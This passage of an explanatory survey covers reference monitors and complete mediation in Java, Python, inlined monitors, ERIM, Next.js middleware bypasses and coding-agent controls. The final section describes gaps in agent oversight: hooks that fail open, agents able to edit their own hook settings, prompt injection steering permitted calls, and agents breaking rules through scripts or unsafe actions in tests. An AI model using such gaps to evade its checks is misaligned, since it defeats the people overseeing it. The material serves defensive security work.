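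Many developers granted all permissions to everything. These included the permission to replace the Security Manager, so the code being checked could turn off the checks. Permissions also interacted in unexpected ways, and a series of individually safe operations could together do something that should have required a stronger permission. The checks were slow, and Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line. OpenJDK added that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 software weaknesses that industry experts ranked as most dangerous in 2020.

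Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025. Trying to start a program with the manager on produces an error and Java exits, so this case fails closed. Most older libraries skip their check if there is no current manager. In Java 24 there never is one, so these libraries keep working unchecked. If a library calls one of the manager's checking methods directly, the call is refused. Mullan and Buckley rejected making these methods always approve, because an application could then run insecurely without its maintainer knowing.

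Neither proposal argues that a check inside the process is impossible, but developers had written roughly 4,000 tests for the Security Manager, including tests against specific exploits that had let untrusted code escape. Mullan and Buckley advise anyone who needs to confine a Java application to do it from outside, with containers, virtual machines or operating-system features such as seccomp.

### Python's audit hooks

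*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed audit hooks for Python, mainly so that administrators could see what Python programs do. A monitoring tool that records every use of a machine's usual download program might still miss a download that Python performs itself. Python has had the hooks since version 3.8.

Python's runtime and standard library raise an event when a program performs certain operations, such as opening a file, importing a module, compiling text into code, connecting to a network address or loading a native library. Each event has a name and arguments, for example the file's path. The runtime passes the event to each hook in turn, and a hook can log it, raise an error that aborts the operation, or end the process. Python has no function for removing a hook. The events add little overhead when no hook is present, and most benchmarks ran within about 5 percent of their earlier speed.

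Dower explained why the hooks are not a sandbox, even though they can abort an operation as a policy check would. Python itself needs the functions that a sandbox would have to forbid. For example, it compiles text into code whenever it imports a module from source, so removing compilation entirely breaks imports. If any compilation function remains, a program has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower knew of no general way to tell whether a given operation is safe, and noted that every past attempt to sandbox the standard version of Python had failed.

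In 2021 a hacking contest used audit hooks as a sandbox anyway, which led to several problem reports to Python's security team. vstinner (2021), a Python core developer, replied that the events amount to a deny list, so the hooks "cannot be safe or complete by design". The hooks miss any sensitive operation that has no audit event. christian.heimes (2021), who had approved Dower's proposal, pointed out that hooks may also fail to run late in the interpreter's shutdown, which complete mediation explicitly includes.

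Adding events does not solve a separate problem, which is that the hook and the code it checks share the same privileges. According to the documentation for Python's *sys* module, malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" a hook added from Python. The hook is an object in the program's own memory, and the standard module ctypes lets Python code read and write memory at any address. The documentation therefore requires, at a minimum, that an administrator install any security-sensitive hook from C before the runtime starts, so that no Python code runs first, and remove or closely monitor modules like ctypes. Even then, a native library that opens a file by calling the operating system directly raises no event.

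*PEP 551* (Dower, 2017), a companion proposal that Dower later withdrew, recommended using the hooks more to detect attacks than to prevent them. A hook should log an event before it tries to block anything, and the logs should be sent off the machine as soon as possible. A program that takes control of its process can disable the hook, but it cannot erase records already stored elsewhere.

Dower's example configuration blocks one Python function that runs shell commands and allows another, on the grounds that attackers can more easily trick an application into calling the first. This leaves a gap like the one between `write_file` and `run_shell`, but Dower left it open deliberately and relied on the system's log of new processes to cover it. For untrusted code, Dower advised running Python unrestricted inside a virtual machine or something at least as strong.

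### Inlined reference monitors

Some Java applications had used the Security Manager only to stop plug-ins from shutting down the whole program with `System.exit`. For these, Mullan and Buckley published a small tool that rewrites an application's code as it loads and replaces each direct call to `System.exit` with an error. This is enough for non-malicious plug-ins, but a hostile one can still end the program in other ways, because the tool looks for only one instruction and skips the Java platform's own code.

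A rewriter can do much better. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, built one that produces inlined reference monitors, meaning checks that a tool inserts into a program's compiled code before the program runs. The policy takes the form of a security automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. If no rule allows the program's next step, the program halts. To forbid sending messages after reading a file, the automaton needs two states, one for "no file read yet" and one for "file read". SASI then works in four phases:

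1. It inserts a copy of the automaton before every instruction.
2. It evaluates each rule as far as the next instruction allows. An addition, for example, is neither a file read nor a message.
3. It deletes the rules that cannot apply at that point.
4. It translates what remains into machine code.

In the finished program, the code before each file read records the change of state, and the code before each message send halts the program if a read has happened. Most other instructions need no check for this policy.

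SASI also has to protect the inserted code, because that code shares the program's memory. The program must not change the variables that hold the automaton's state or jump past the inserted code. It must also not alter its own instructions or load new ones, since those would contain no checks.

On ordinary x86 processors, SASI met these demands by adding a second policy to every program. This policy lets the program write only to its own data, and jump, call or return only to known destinations. Erlingsson and Schneider gave an informal proof that it is sufficient. Suppose some instruction is the first to subvert the monitor. It must be a write, a jump, a call or a return, and SASI has placed a check directly before each of these. Since nothing has subverted the monitor yet, that check is intact and has just run. It would have stopped the instruction, so no instruction can be the first to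 subvert the monitor.

The proof assumes that the program was compiled with gcc, whose output follows certain conventions. The memory policy alone made three test programs take 1.4 to 3.6 times as long to run.

The Java version of SASI got this protection from the language, but it had to forbid programs from loading new classes while running and from using reflection, which lets a program find and call its own parts by name. Erlingsson and Schneider used it to rebuild the Java 1.1 Security Manager from a policy about four pages long, and found no measurable difference in overhead. An administrator could add a check at a new place by editing only the policy, whereas Sun's version required a new release of Java. A follow-up paper, *IRM Enforcement of Java Stack Inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000), did the same for stack inspection, and one of its two versions was about as fast as the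 built-in one.

SASI's own trusted code for x86 was about 5,000 lines, few enough for someone to examine, but Erlingsson and Schneider did not think either prototype could become a practical tool. Their policy language was awkward, and x86 code does not mark where functions begin, so policy authors had to recognise function calls from patterns of instructions. Checking every relevant call is also hard in object-oriented languages, because the function a call reaches can depend on an object that exists only at run time. In *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, Vanoverberghe and Piessens describe complete mediation in these languages as "non-trivial".

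### ERIM and protection by the processor

Hardware can take over part of this work. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018) uses memory protection keys, a feature of some Intel processors that divides a process's memory into as many as 16 domains. A register determines which domains the running code may read or write, and the processor enforces this on every access without added overhead. ERIM keeps the trusted component's data in its own domain and closes that domain while the rest of the program runs.

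This alone would not stop hostile code, because any code in the process can change the register with a single instruction. ERIM therefore scans the program's machine code before running it. It accepts an instruction that changes the register only if the trusted component's official entry point follows immediately, or if a short test follows that ends the program when the protected domain is open. An attacker who jumps to one of these instructions can only enter the trusted component in the normal way or end the program. ERIM can therefore leave the program's other jumps unrestricted, which avoids much of the overhead of a system like SASI.

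The bytes of the forbidden instructions can also occur by accident inside longer instructions. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched 204,370 program files from five Linux distributions and found 1,213 occurrences of the instructions that can change the register. A standard tool could decode 1,023 of them, and ERIM's rewriter replaced all of those with equivalent code. ERIM also has to inspect any code that the program loads later. It relies on the kernel for this, using either seccomp with a supervising process or a small Linux security module.

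The overhead depends mostly on how often the program switches into the trusted component and back. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues measured this overhead in the NGINX web server after isolating its encryption keys, and in the SQLite database library after separating it from the JavaScript runtime that used it.

| Test | Switches per second | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| NGINX, same small file each time (worst case) | 1.2 million | 4.8% |
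| NGINX, pages from a copy of Wikipedia | 615,000 | 2.7% |
| SQLite, average of 32 tests | varies | 4.3% |
| SQLite, slowest test | 8.2 million | 15.4% |

A call into the trusted component and back took 69 processor cycles, less than half the time of the simplest system call. This speed makes it practical to protect data that a program uses a million times a second.

ERIM protects the check's memory and entry points but does not make the program call the check. In the basic design, the rest of the program can still write a file by making a system call directly. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues describe an extension in which the kernel blocks restricted system calls unless the register shows that the trusted component made them.

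The kernel can undermine the memory protection too. In *PKU Pitfalls*, Connor, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) bypassed two such systems by using ordinary kernel functions that access a process's memory without respecting the divisions inside it. Blocking those functions with an existing type of sandbox was slow. In *Jenny*, Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues (2022) later added system-call filtering to this kind of isolation, with 0 to 5 percent overhead on NGINX.

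### When a check in the process can be a reference monitor

SASI and ERIM suggest that a check can share a process with hostile code and still be a reference monitor, but only under these conditions:

- The code under the check cannot write to the check's instructions, rules or state.
- That code can reach a protected operation only by a route that goes through the check.
- No new code runs until a trusted tool has inspected it.
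- The kernel refuses any request for a protected effect that has not passed the check, unless the code cannot make system calls of its own.
- The parts that guarantee all this are small enough to analyse and test completely.

A memory-safe language can meet the first two conditions if the program loads no native code, but the language runtime then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and modern runtimes are very large. This was a serious obstacle for Java, whose libraries alone had over 1,000 methods with checks. A Python hook fails the first condition if the program can use ctypes. ERIM's library is only 569 lines long, but its trusted computing base also includes the processor, the kernel and the component it protects, and that component must be free of exploitable memory errors.

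The fourth condition is easy to overlook because it concerns code outside the process. Without it, even a perfectly protected check covers only actions that go through the managed path. The same applies to policy engines inside AI agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that its engine sees each action before it takes effect and that nothing has compromised the code that intercepts the action.

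### What full coverage cannot provide

Some policies are out of reach even for a monitor that meets every condition. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it if the next one would break the policy. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy has three features:

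1. The policy judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If the policy rejects the beginning of a run, it rejects every continuation. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
3. If the policy rejects a run, it already rejects some finite beginning of that run. Otherwise there would be no step at which to halt.

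Policies with these features are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is a forbidden operation. A rule that everyone must eventually get to use a resource is not, because access may still come however long someone has waited. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it one. Schneider noted, however, that such monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For example, they cannot enforce a maximum waiting time, because time keeps passing after they halt a program.

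A ban on leaking secrets fails for another reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the program would have sent a different message if the secret had been different, and a single run is not enough to determine that.

This limit applies even when there is no coverage gap. According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the theorem assumes that the monitor gets control at every relevant event and that nobody can subvert it. In the earlier notation, it assumes that M = P. More hooks can close a coverage gap, but they do not help a monitor detect leaks, because it already gets control at every step and still lacks the information it needs. Monitors that can also hold back an action and release it later, for example, can enforce some additional policies.

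A monitor that can only halt the program has to enforce a stricter rule than the one its owner wants. SASI's example, that a program may send no messages after reading a file, is a safety property. It prevents a program from reading a secret file and then sending its contents, but it also blocks every harmless message the program would have sent after reading any file.

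## Web middleware as the only access check: the Next.js flaw of 2025

The Java and Python checks shared a process with the code they restricted. A website's access check is usually easier to enforce, because visitors can only send requests to the server, not run code on it. But visitors control everything in those requests. In 2025 researchers reported that adding one line to a request could switch off the access check on many sites built with Next.js, a widely used open-source framework for building websites in JavaScript. The company Vercel created and maintains Next.js.

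### Why developers put the check in middleware

Middleware is code that a web framework runs on an incoming request before passing the request to the page that will answer it. A Next.js site has one middleware function, in its own file. The function can let the request continue, change it, redirect the visitor to another address or answer the request directly. It runs on every request by default, but developers can limit it to certain addresses with a setting called the matcher.

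This makes middleware a convenient policy enforcement point. If a site has forty pages for logged-in customers, a few lines of middleware in one file can cover them all, so the developer doesn't have to put a login check in each page or remember to add one to each new page. The code reads the visitor's login cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, and redirects the visitor to the login page if the cookie is missing or invalid. An older Next.js upgrade guide used this kind of login check as its example.

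### A marker that anyone could send

Middleware sometimes fetches something from its own site. That fetch is also a request, so it would start the middleware again, which would make another fetch, and so on endlessly. To prevent this loop, Next.js marked the requests that middleware made by adding a header, which is a labelled line of text sent with a request. When a marked request arrived, the framework skipped the middleware and went straight to the page. According to Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), the marker had to travel in a header because middleware ran in a separate process from the code that renders pages.

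Any visitor can add headers to a request, and the framework did not verify that the marker came from its own middleware. A visitor who sent the marker therefore skipped the middleware, including any login or permission check in it, and received the page as if they had passed.

LogRocket reports that two outside researchers, Rachid Allam and Yasser Allam, found the flaw while reading the framework's source code. It is catalogued as CVE-2025-29927, and OSV's *Authorization Bypass in Next.js Middleware* (2025) lists its severity as critical, at 9.1 out of 10. According to the Next.js advisory (2025), the score is high because an attacker needed only network access, with no account and no action by another user, and could both read and change protected data. In April 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the official record at MITRE, listing no exploitation so far but noting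 that attackers could automate the attack.

### Which sites were exposed, and for how long

Exposure depended on where a site ran.

| Hosting | Exposed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own server, running the standard Next.js server | Yes | The Next.js server did its own routing and obeyed the marker |
| Vercel, Netlify or Cloudflare Workers | No | A separate system handled the routing |
| Static export, where the site consists of files built in advance | No | Middleware does not run at all |

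Vercel described its own platform as "incidentally invulnerable" because the separate routing that protected it had not been designed as a defence against this attack. A static export, shown in the last row, did not have the flaw, but a login check in its middleware would never run. The same source code can therefore have a working check on one kind of hosting and no check on another.

On the exposed servers, the flaw let requests bypass an access rule only if the site enforced that rule in middleware and did not check it again later, according to the Next.js maintainers' notice *CVE-2025-29927* (2025).

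The researchers reported the flaw on 27 February 2025. Their first report covered only version 12, which was old, so Vercel's security team gave it low priority. On 1 March the researchers reported that newer versions were also affected, but the team did not pass the report to the Next.js engineers until 14 March. The engineers confirmed the flaw that day and released the first patch three days later.

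| Version | Fixed in | Release date | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.2.3 | 18 March | 19 |
| 14 | 14.2.25 | 17 March | 18 |
| 13 | 13.5.9 | 22 March | 23 |
| 12 | 12.3.5 | 23 March | 24 |
| 11 (after 11.1.4) | No patch | – | – |

The advisory became public on 21 March, a day or two before patches were available for versions 12 and 13. Until then, owners of sites on those versions could protect them by blocking outside requests that carried the marker before those requests reached Next.js. This workaround was the only remedy available for version 11.

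The first patch kept the marker but added an identifier, so that the server could recognise its own requests and remove the marker from any others. But the server used the same identifier for many requests and sent it with every fetch the middleware made, including requests to other companies' servers. Those companies could have used it to imitate an internal request. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30218* (2025) rates this second flaw as low severity, and further patches followed in April. Vercel also brought forward its existing plan to remove the loop prevention from middleware, a change that removes the need to tell genuine markers from forged ones.

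### A correct check that did not run

A correct login check in middleware could still be bypassed, because untrusted input controlled a condition for skipping it. The check therefore failed Anderson's requirement that it run every time, even though it was tamperproof in the ordinary sense (visitors could not edit it) and often short enough to read in a minute.

The small-size requirement is also harder to meet than it appears. To confirm that the check always runs, a reviewer has to read the framework code that decides when to call it. That code is much longer than the check, and the site's developer did not write it.

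Next.js was meant to exempt only its own middleware from the check, since that middleware was already part of the trusted computing base. But it identified the middleware by a marker that anyone could copy to gain the same exemption. This violated Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

A developer who visited a protected page without logging in would have seen the redirect, but that test shows only that M, the set of validly checked paths, contains at least one path. A more useful review would list every condition under which the framework skips the check, and who can set the values that each condition depends on.

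Developers can also create such conditions themselves. According to *proxy.js*, the Next.js reference page for middleware under its current name, the matcher can make the function run only on requests that have, or lack, a particular header or cookie. This is harmless if the function only records visits, but if it contains the site's only login check, visitors may again be able to decide whether the check runs, since they choose which headers and cookies to send.

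### More bypasses in 2026

In May 2026 Vercel released fixes for 13 advisories, several of which concerned ways around middleware.

CVE-2026-44574 is the closest to the 2025 flaw. It affected pages whose address contains a variable part, such as a customer number. The framework let ordinary requests supply parameters that only its own routing should have set. According to Corgea's *Next.js has a Middleware / Proxy bypass through dynamic route parameter injection*, these parameters could change the value the page used without changing the visible address. This check-use mismatch meant that middleware could approve a request for one customer's page and the page could then show another's. The fix accepts such parameters only from trusted parts of the routing.

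Next.js gives a page extra addresses so that browsers can load parts of it in advance. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44575* (2026) explains that these addresses could lead to a protected page without matching the middleware's rule, so the access check did not cover them. OSV's *Next.js has a Middleware / Proxy bypass in App Router applications* (2026) records that the first fix did not work for some sites built with Turbopack, one of the framework's build tools. Another bypass affected sites that used the framework's language settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-44573* (2026) traces it to version 12.2.0, the release in which Next.js first declared middleware stable.

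Two months later, *July 2026 Security Release* (Imm, Story and Silbermann, 2026) announced a fix for another bypass, which affected some sites built with Turbopack and set up for a single language.

These flaws recur partly because middleware runs before routing. It has to predict from the request which page the framework will choose under its own rules. If the prediction is wrong, the check covers the wrong page or none. System-call wrappers had much the same problem when they approved a file name before the kernel looked it up.

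The flaws of May 2026 were also harder to block from outside the application. In 2025 a site owner could filter out a single marker, but a firewall could not reliably stop the May flaws, so Vercel added no firewall rules for them. In *Upcoming Next.js December Security Release*, Imm, Mohammad and Rahal (2026) announced eight high-severity fixes for 15 December but did not yet say what they concern.

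### New advice and a new name

Vercel's postmortem advised against using middleware as the only protection for a page. The current Next.js authentication guide recommends making most security checks as close as possible to the source of the data. It distinguishes "optimistic" checks, which rely on the login data in the cookie, from "secure" checks, which consult the database. Middleware should make only optimistic checks, because it runs on every request and a database query each time would slow the site down. The cookie may be out of date, for example if an administrator has ended the user's session since the browser received it.

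In version 16 the maintainers renamed middleware "proxy". Next.js' *Renaming Middleware to Proxy* explains that the old name led developers to confuse the feature with one in Express.js, another web framework, and "can encourage misuse". The maintainers chose the new name to suggest a boundary in front of the application. They now recommend the feature only as a last resort, though they do not cite the 2025 flaw as a reason. The bypasses of May and July 2026 affected the feature under both names.

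### Does a check next to the data cover every path?

The recommended place for the check is a data access layer, a module that makes the site's database queries and checks permissions in the same functions. For example, a function that deletes a blog post first looks up the post and confirms that the logged-in user wrote it. Middleware could not confirm this from the address and the cookie alone.

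Developers could instead repeat the check by hand wherever a request enters the application, but this only produces several managed paths. The Next.js data-security guide, updated in November 2026, gives the example of an administrator's page with a button that deletes records. The button calls a server action, a server function that browsers can invoke. Anyone can send a request to that function directly, so the login check on the page does not protect it. Middleware may not protect it either, because it can stop covering the function without warning if a developer moves the function to another page or edits the matcher.

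A data access layer is a better place for the check because these routes pass through it. According to the authentication guide, the check is guaranteed to run wherever the application calls the layer's function for fetching a user. This is complete mediation only if no other code can reach the user's data.

The data-security guide therefore tells auditors to check that no code outside the layer imports the database packages or the environment variables, where sites usually keep the database password. This is close to a direct test of whether M = P. It is also fairly easy, because the auditor searches the source code for a short list of imports, whereas the Linux researchers had to trace chains of function calls through the kernel.

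The result holds only if developers follow the rule. Any server code in the same process can still load a database package and read the password, so the layer protects against forgetful developers much better than against a hostile third-party library. A stronger arrangement puts the permission checks and the password in a separate service that the pages must call. The guide recommends this to organisations that already have such services. A hostile library in the website could still misuse visitors' logins, but it could no longer query the database directly.

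Next.js can build a page in advance and serve the same copy to everyone, so a visitor's request triggers no query for the data access layer to check. The authentication guide recommends using the proxy function to protect such pages, for instance articles behind a paywall. The maintainers call the proxy check a last resort, but it may be the only check on these pages.

Caches cause a similar problem because they store the result of one request and reuse it for others. *September 2026 Security Release* (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026) describes a flaw in editors' previews of unpublished content. If an ordinary visitor's request overlapped with an editor's, the visitor could receive the draft without logging in, and the framework could then save the draft in a page that it served to everyone. *Next.js Patch Fixes Cross-Tenant Data Leak in use cache* (Firerun, 2026) reports a high-severity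 flaw, fixed in November, that could give one customer organisation's cached data to another. A permission check inside the data-fetching function does not prevent this, because the function does not run when the cache already holds a result.

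## Coding agents: hooks before tool calls and checks in the operating system

A coding agent is an AI agent that works on software. Unlike a website's visitors, it can write a program, run it on the developer's machine and read the result. Its harness usually gives the model one tool for editing files and another for running shell commands, like `write_file` and `run_shell` in the earlier example. Most coding agents let developers attach a hook to these tools. Some newer systems instead check operations when they reach the operating system, whichever program requested them.

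### One tool call in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Suppose the model wants to delete a build folder and everything in it, and the developer has set up a hook against such deletions. According to Anthropic's hook reference, the call then goes through six steps:

1. The model writes a tool call that names the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and gives the command as its argument.
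2. Before it runs the tool, the harness raises an event named PreToolUse.
3. The harness compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, which here is "Bash". An optional condition can also test the command. If either one doesn't match, the harness skips the hook.
4. The harness starts the hook, often a short script, and sends it the tool's name, the arguments and details such as the current folder.
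5. The script recognises a forbidden deletion and returns "deny" with a reason.
6. The harness cancels the call and gives the model the reason.

The hook is the policy decision point, and the harness is the enforcement point. A hook can return "deny", "allow", "ask" or "defer". "Ask" sends the question to the user, and "defer" pauses the call so that another program can collect an answer. If hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence, followed by "defer", "ask" and "allow". If a hook returns nothing, Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules to the call.

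The harness expands relative file paths before it passes them to the hook, so writing the same path differently does not get past a rule. But an absolute path can still contain a symbolic link. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a link inside a project that leads to a payroll folder outside it. The check in the slides resolves the path before comparing it with the project folder.

A hook can also rewrite a call's arguments, so the call that runs may differ from the one that was checked. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews many calls in place of the user. If a hook changes a call after that review, the classifier has not seen the version about to run. Claude Code can therefore deny the changed call and let the model submit the new version for review. If the model repeats that version exactly, the harness does not apply any further rewriting by the hook.

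### When the hook fails or never runs

These hooks fail open by default, so the call can still go ahead if the script crashes, returns malformed output or does not exist. Anthropic warns that a policy hook with a mistyped path in the settings never runs, and the user sees only an error notice. A script that ends with exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, does not block the call either, because only exit code 2 does.

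Hooks have a default time limit of ten minutes. When a hook reaches the limit, the harness cancels it and the call continues to the permission rules. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to "block", which makes hooks that run a command or contact a web address fail closed.

Whether a hook runs can also depend on the platform. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code has no Bash tool and runs commands through PowerShell, so a hook that matches only "Bash" never runs. Next.js sites had a similar problem that depended on the type of hosting.

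Some inputs reach the model without a tool call. If the user mentions a file with an @ sign, the harness normally copies its contents into the prompt, and a hook on the Read tool does not run. Because the user chooses to do this, the gap matters mainly for rules about what the model may read. A permission rule against reading the file also covers files mentioned this way.

New tools can create more ways around a check, as io_uring did in Linux. Claude Code's Monitor tool also starts shell commands, but hooks that match "Bash" did not cover these commands before version 2.1.314.

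Shared privilege is also a risk, because the agent may be able to edit the hooks that check it. A project's hooks usually sit in a `.claude` folder inside the project, and Claude Code normally picks up edits to its hook settings automatically. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, writes to that folder normally require the user's approval, but one mode skips all approval prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments such as containers. Organisations can also put hooks in centrally managed settings, which a project's settings cannot turn off.

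### Permission rules and the sandbox

Claude Code has two other controls, which cover different paths. According to the University of Vermont's guide, the harness applies permission rules before a tool runs, checking "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow". A rule against reading a file stops the built-in Read tool from opening it. But the rule does not apply to a Python program that the model starts through Bash, so that program can still open the file.

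The sandbox covers this second path. The operating system limits which files Bash and any program it starts can write to, and which network addresses they can reach. The built-in file tools do not run through Bash, so they still need the permission rules.

The sandbox is off by default, according to the UT Austin slides. Even when enabled, it can fail open. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, if the sandbox cannot start, for instance because some software is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. An administrator who relies on the sandbox has to change the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make this a hard failure.

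### Can injected text bypass the hook?

Prompt injection hides instructions in text an agent will read, such as a web page or a comment in a file, so that the model will follow them. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes a standard for hooks called the Open Agent Passport and claims that prompt injection cannot override it. The harness calls the hook, so injected text that leads the model to request a forbidden action does not affect whether the check runs. The check also uses no language model. It compares the call with a signed list of the agent's permissions and limits and always gives the same answer for the same input.

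Uchibeke's company tested this in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost everything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. None of the 879 attempts at the hardest level did. In several sessions, participants led the model to treat a transfer as legitimate, but the policy check then blocked it.

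The contest supports the claim for calls that the harness sends to the hook. It provides much less evidence about how well a useful policy would hold up, because the hardest level gave the agent no permissions and a spending limit of $0. The setting was also favourable to the defence because the agent had a narrow job and requested transfers through a dedicated tool. This was somewhat like the query system that Anderson's panel thought it could secure because users could not write programs.

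Because a coding agent can write code, injected text may not need to get a forbidden call past the hook. It could instead lead the model to make a permitted call, such as running the project's tests, when those tests contain the harmful code. The hook runs as promised and approves the call. Uchibeke's claim therefore holds for calls that the harness dispatches, but does not cover what a program does after it starts.

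Uchibeke acknowledges most of this. The formal argument assumes that the harness calls the hook correctly. The paper excludes actions outside the tool-call interface and recommends a sandbox as well as the hook. The check also treats each call separately, so several small payments can together exceed a limit that each one stays within.

The standard's requirement that a call fail if the authorisation service is unavailable also depends on the harness. In Claude Code, one of the supported harnesses, a hook that crashes or times out lets the call continue unless someone has set `onFailure`. The software that connects the harness to the authorisation service therefore has to turn every error into an explicit denial, which it cannot do if it never starts.

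### What developers ask of coding agents

Whether a check on tool calls is enough depends partly on the rules that people want to enforce. Developers often write these rules in plain language, in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the agent reads when it starts. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 84 such files from 64 popular code repositories and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The others only described the project. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100.

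| What a check has to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning or writing | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables over another |
| One event, such as a command or a file access | 29% | Never push code directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

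Zheng and colleagues classify the policies in the last three rows, 83 percent of the total, as observable by the system, but a kernel check could not enforce all of them. Their kernel engine does not inspect file contents, so it targets only the last two rows, which contain 607 policies, or 45 percent of the total.

Policies that depend on several events are a minority, but 81 percent of the repositories had at least one. A hook that checks each call separately cannot enforce them, because enforcement requires a record of earlier events, including those inside programs that the agent started.

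Only 26 percent of the observable policies named the exact commands and files that a check needs. "Run all the tests" means a different command in each project, and "do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has approved in the current session, so an administrator can't write such rules once for every project. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agent turn the policies into precise rules, since it has already read the project, and the kernel enforces them.

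### How ActPlane follows an action

ActPlane is their system for Linux. One of its example rules stops the agent from committing code, which means recording a new version in the project's history, unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source files. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a privileged process loads the engine and any rules from the user or operator into the kernel. The engine consists of eBPF programs, which are small programs that the Linux kernel runs when chosen events occur.
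2. The engine attaches a label to the agent's process. Every program that the agent starts inherits the label, and so does every program that those programs start.
3. When a labelled program changes a source file, the engine records that the project needs a new test run.
4. When the test command finishes successfully, the engine records that too.
5. When a labelled program tries to commit, the engine compares the two records and stops the program if the tests are out of date.
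6. The harness gives the model the reason, for example that it should run the tests first.

A tool-call hook has no equivalent of step 2. If the agent writes a script that commits code, the commit runs in a labelled program, so the rule still applies. Labels can also follow data. A program that reads a file of passwords takes on that file's label, and another rule can then block the program from connecting to the network.

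A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" uses LSM hooks to refuse the operation before it happens. "Kill" ends the program after the operation, which may be too late if the operation was a deletion, for example. "Notify" sends the model a message to guide it but doesn't stop the operation. When an agent translated all 607 policies into rules, 66 percent of the clauses used "notify".

The design also lets the agent add rules for itself and the programs it starts, but not remove or weaken the rules loaded before it began. Someone who takes control of the agent can therefore undermine only the rules that the agent wrote. Zheng and colleagues include the kernel engine and the earlier rules in the trusted computing base but leave out the compiler that translates rules for the kernel, arguing that compiler bugs affect only the agent's own rules. That seems too optimistic, because the operator's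 rules also go through a compiler, and a mistake there could weaken them before the agent starts.

### ActPlane's results

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 38 of the rules. For each rule, an agent produced two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it, for a total of 76 compliant sequences and 114 violations. One of the three violations used a direct tool call, one used a script, and one used a harmless-looking file that caused the forbidden effect. After replaying each sequence, the researchers let the agent continue for up to five steps, and a language model judged the outcome.

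| System | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant sequences handled correctly (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that screens tool calls | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns matched against tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

ActPlane resolved about 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three checks on tool calls. It resolved 3.2 times as many as its own engine with the explanations removed, which scored 27, but that comparison is not between the kernel and a hook.

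A violation counted as resolved only if the agent went back to following the rule. The engine in the kernel detected about three quarters of the violations, whether or not the agent received an explanation of what it had done wrong. The agent complied after nearly 98 percent of detections when it received an explanation and after less than a third when it received only a generic error, so much of the benefit came from the explanations.

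The three checks on tool calls detected only 34 to 40 percent of the violations. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones, as one would expect if the hidden effects occurred on paths the checks didn't cover. Many of ActPlane's misses came from badly written rules. After the agent revised its rules once, the system handled 26 of the remaining 28 violations correctly. But the agent used evidence from the failures to make that revision, so the first result is a better guide to how the system would do on new violations.

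The checks added 1.9 percent to the running time of a replayed agent session with 32 rules loaded. Building the Linux kernel, which starts many programs and opens many files, took 6.5 percent longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4 percent longer with 100. No rule fired during these measurements.

In a separate test with 361 workplace tasks that invited unsafe behaviour, an unrestricted agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the other 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane's engine does not examine. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside a separate service. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these actions but no hook on the path the agent took.

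A rule that names `git` does not match a different program that makes the same commit, although the engine can still observe that program's file writes and network connections. Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that the engine checks "every event delivered to a configured hook". This is weaker than M = P because an effect may produce no such event. The guardscope study, covered in the next section, measured ActPlane's coverage from outside.

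### AgentBouncer: a language model judges system calls

ActPlane needs a rule for each thing it should stop. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead uses a language model to decide what to stop while the agent works. Its opening example is a tool described as checking a code change for errors. The tool does this, but it also deletes a system file that holds group passwords, and nothing in the tool call or its output reveals the deletion.

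AgentBouncer uses seccomp to pause system calls and send them to a supervisor process. The supervisor first looks for an earlier decision about the same operation and then checks a list of 60 kinds of operation that it always allows, such as running standard system programs. If neither check gives a decision, a language model receives the operation, the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model judges whether the operation is safe and necessary for the task. Operations that seem less necessary require greater confidence that they are safe.

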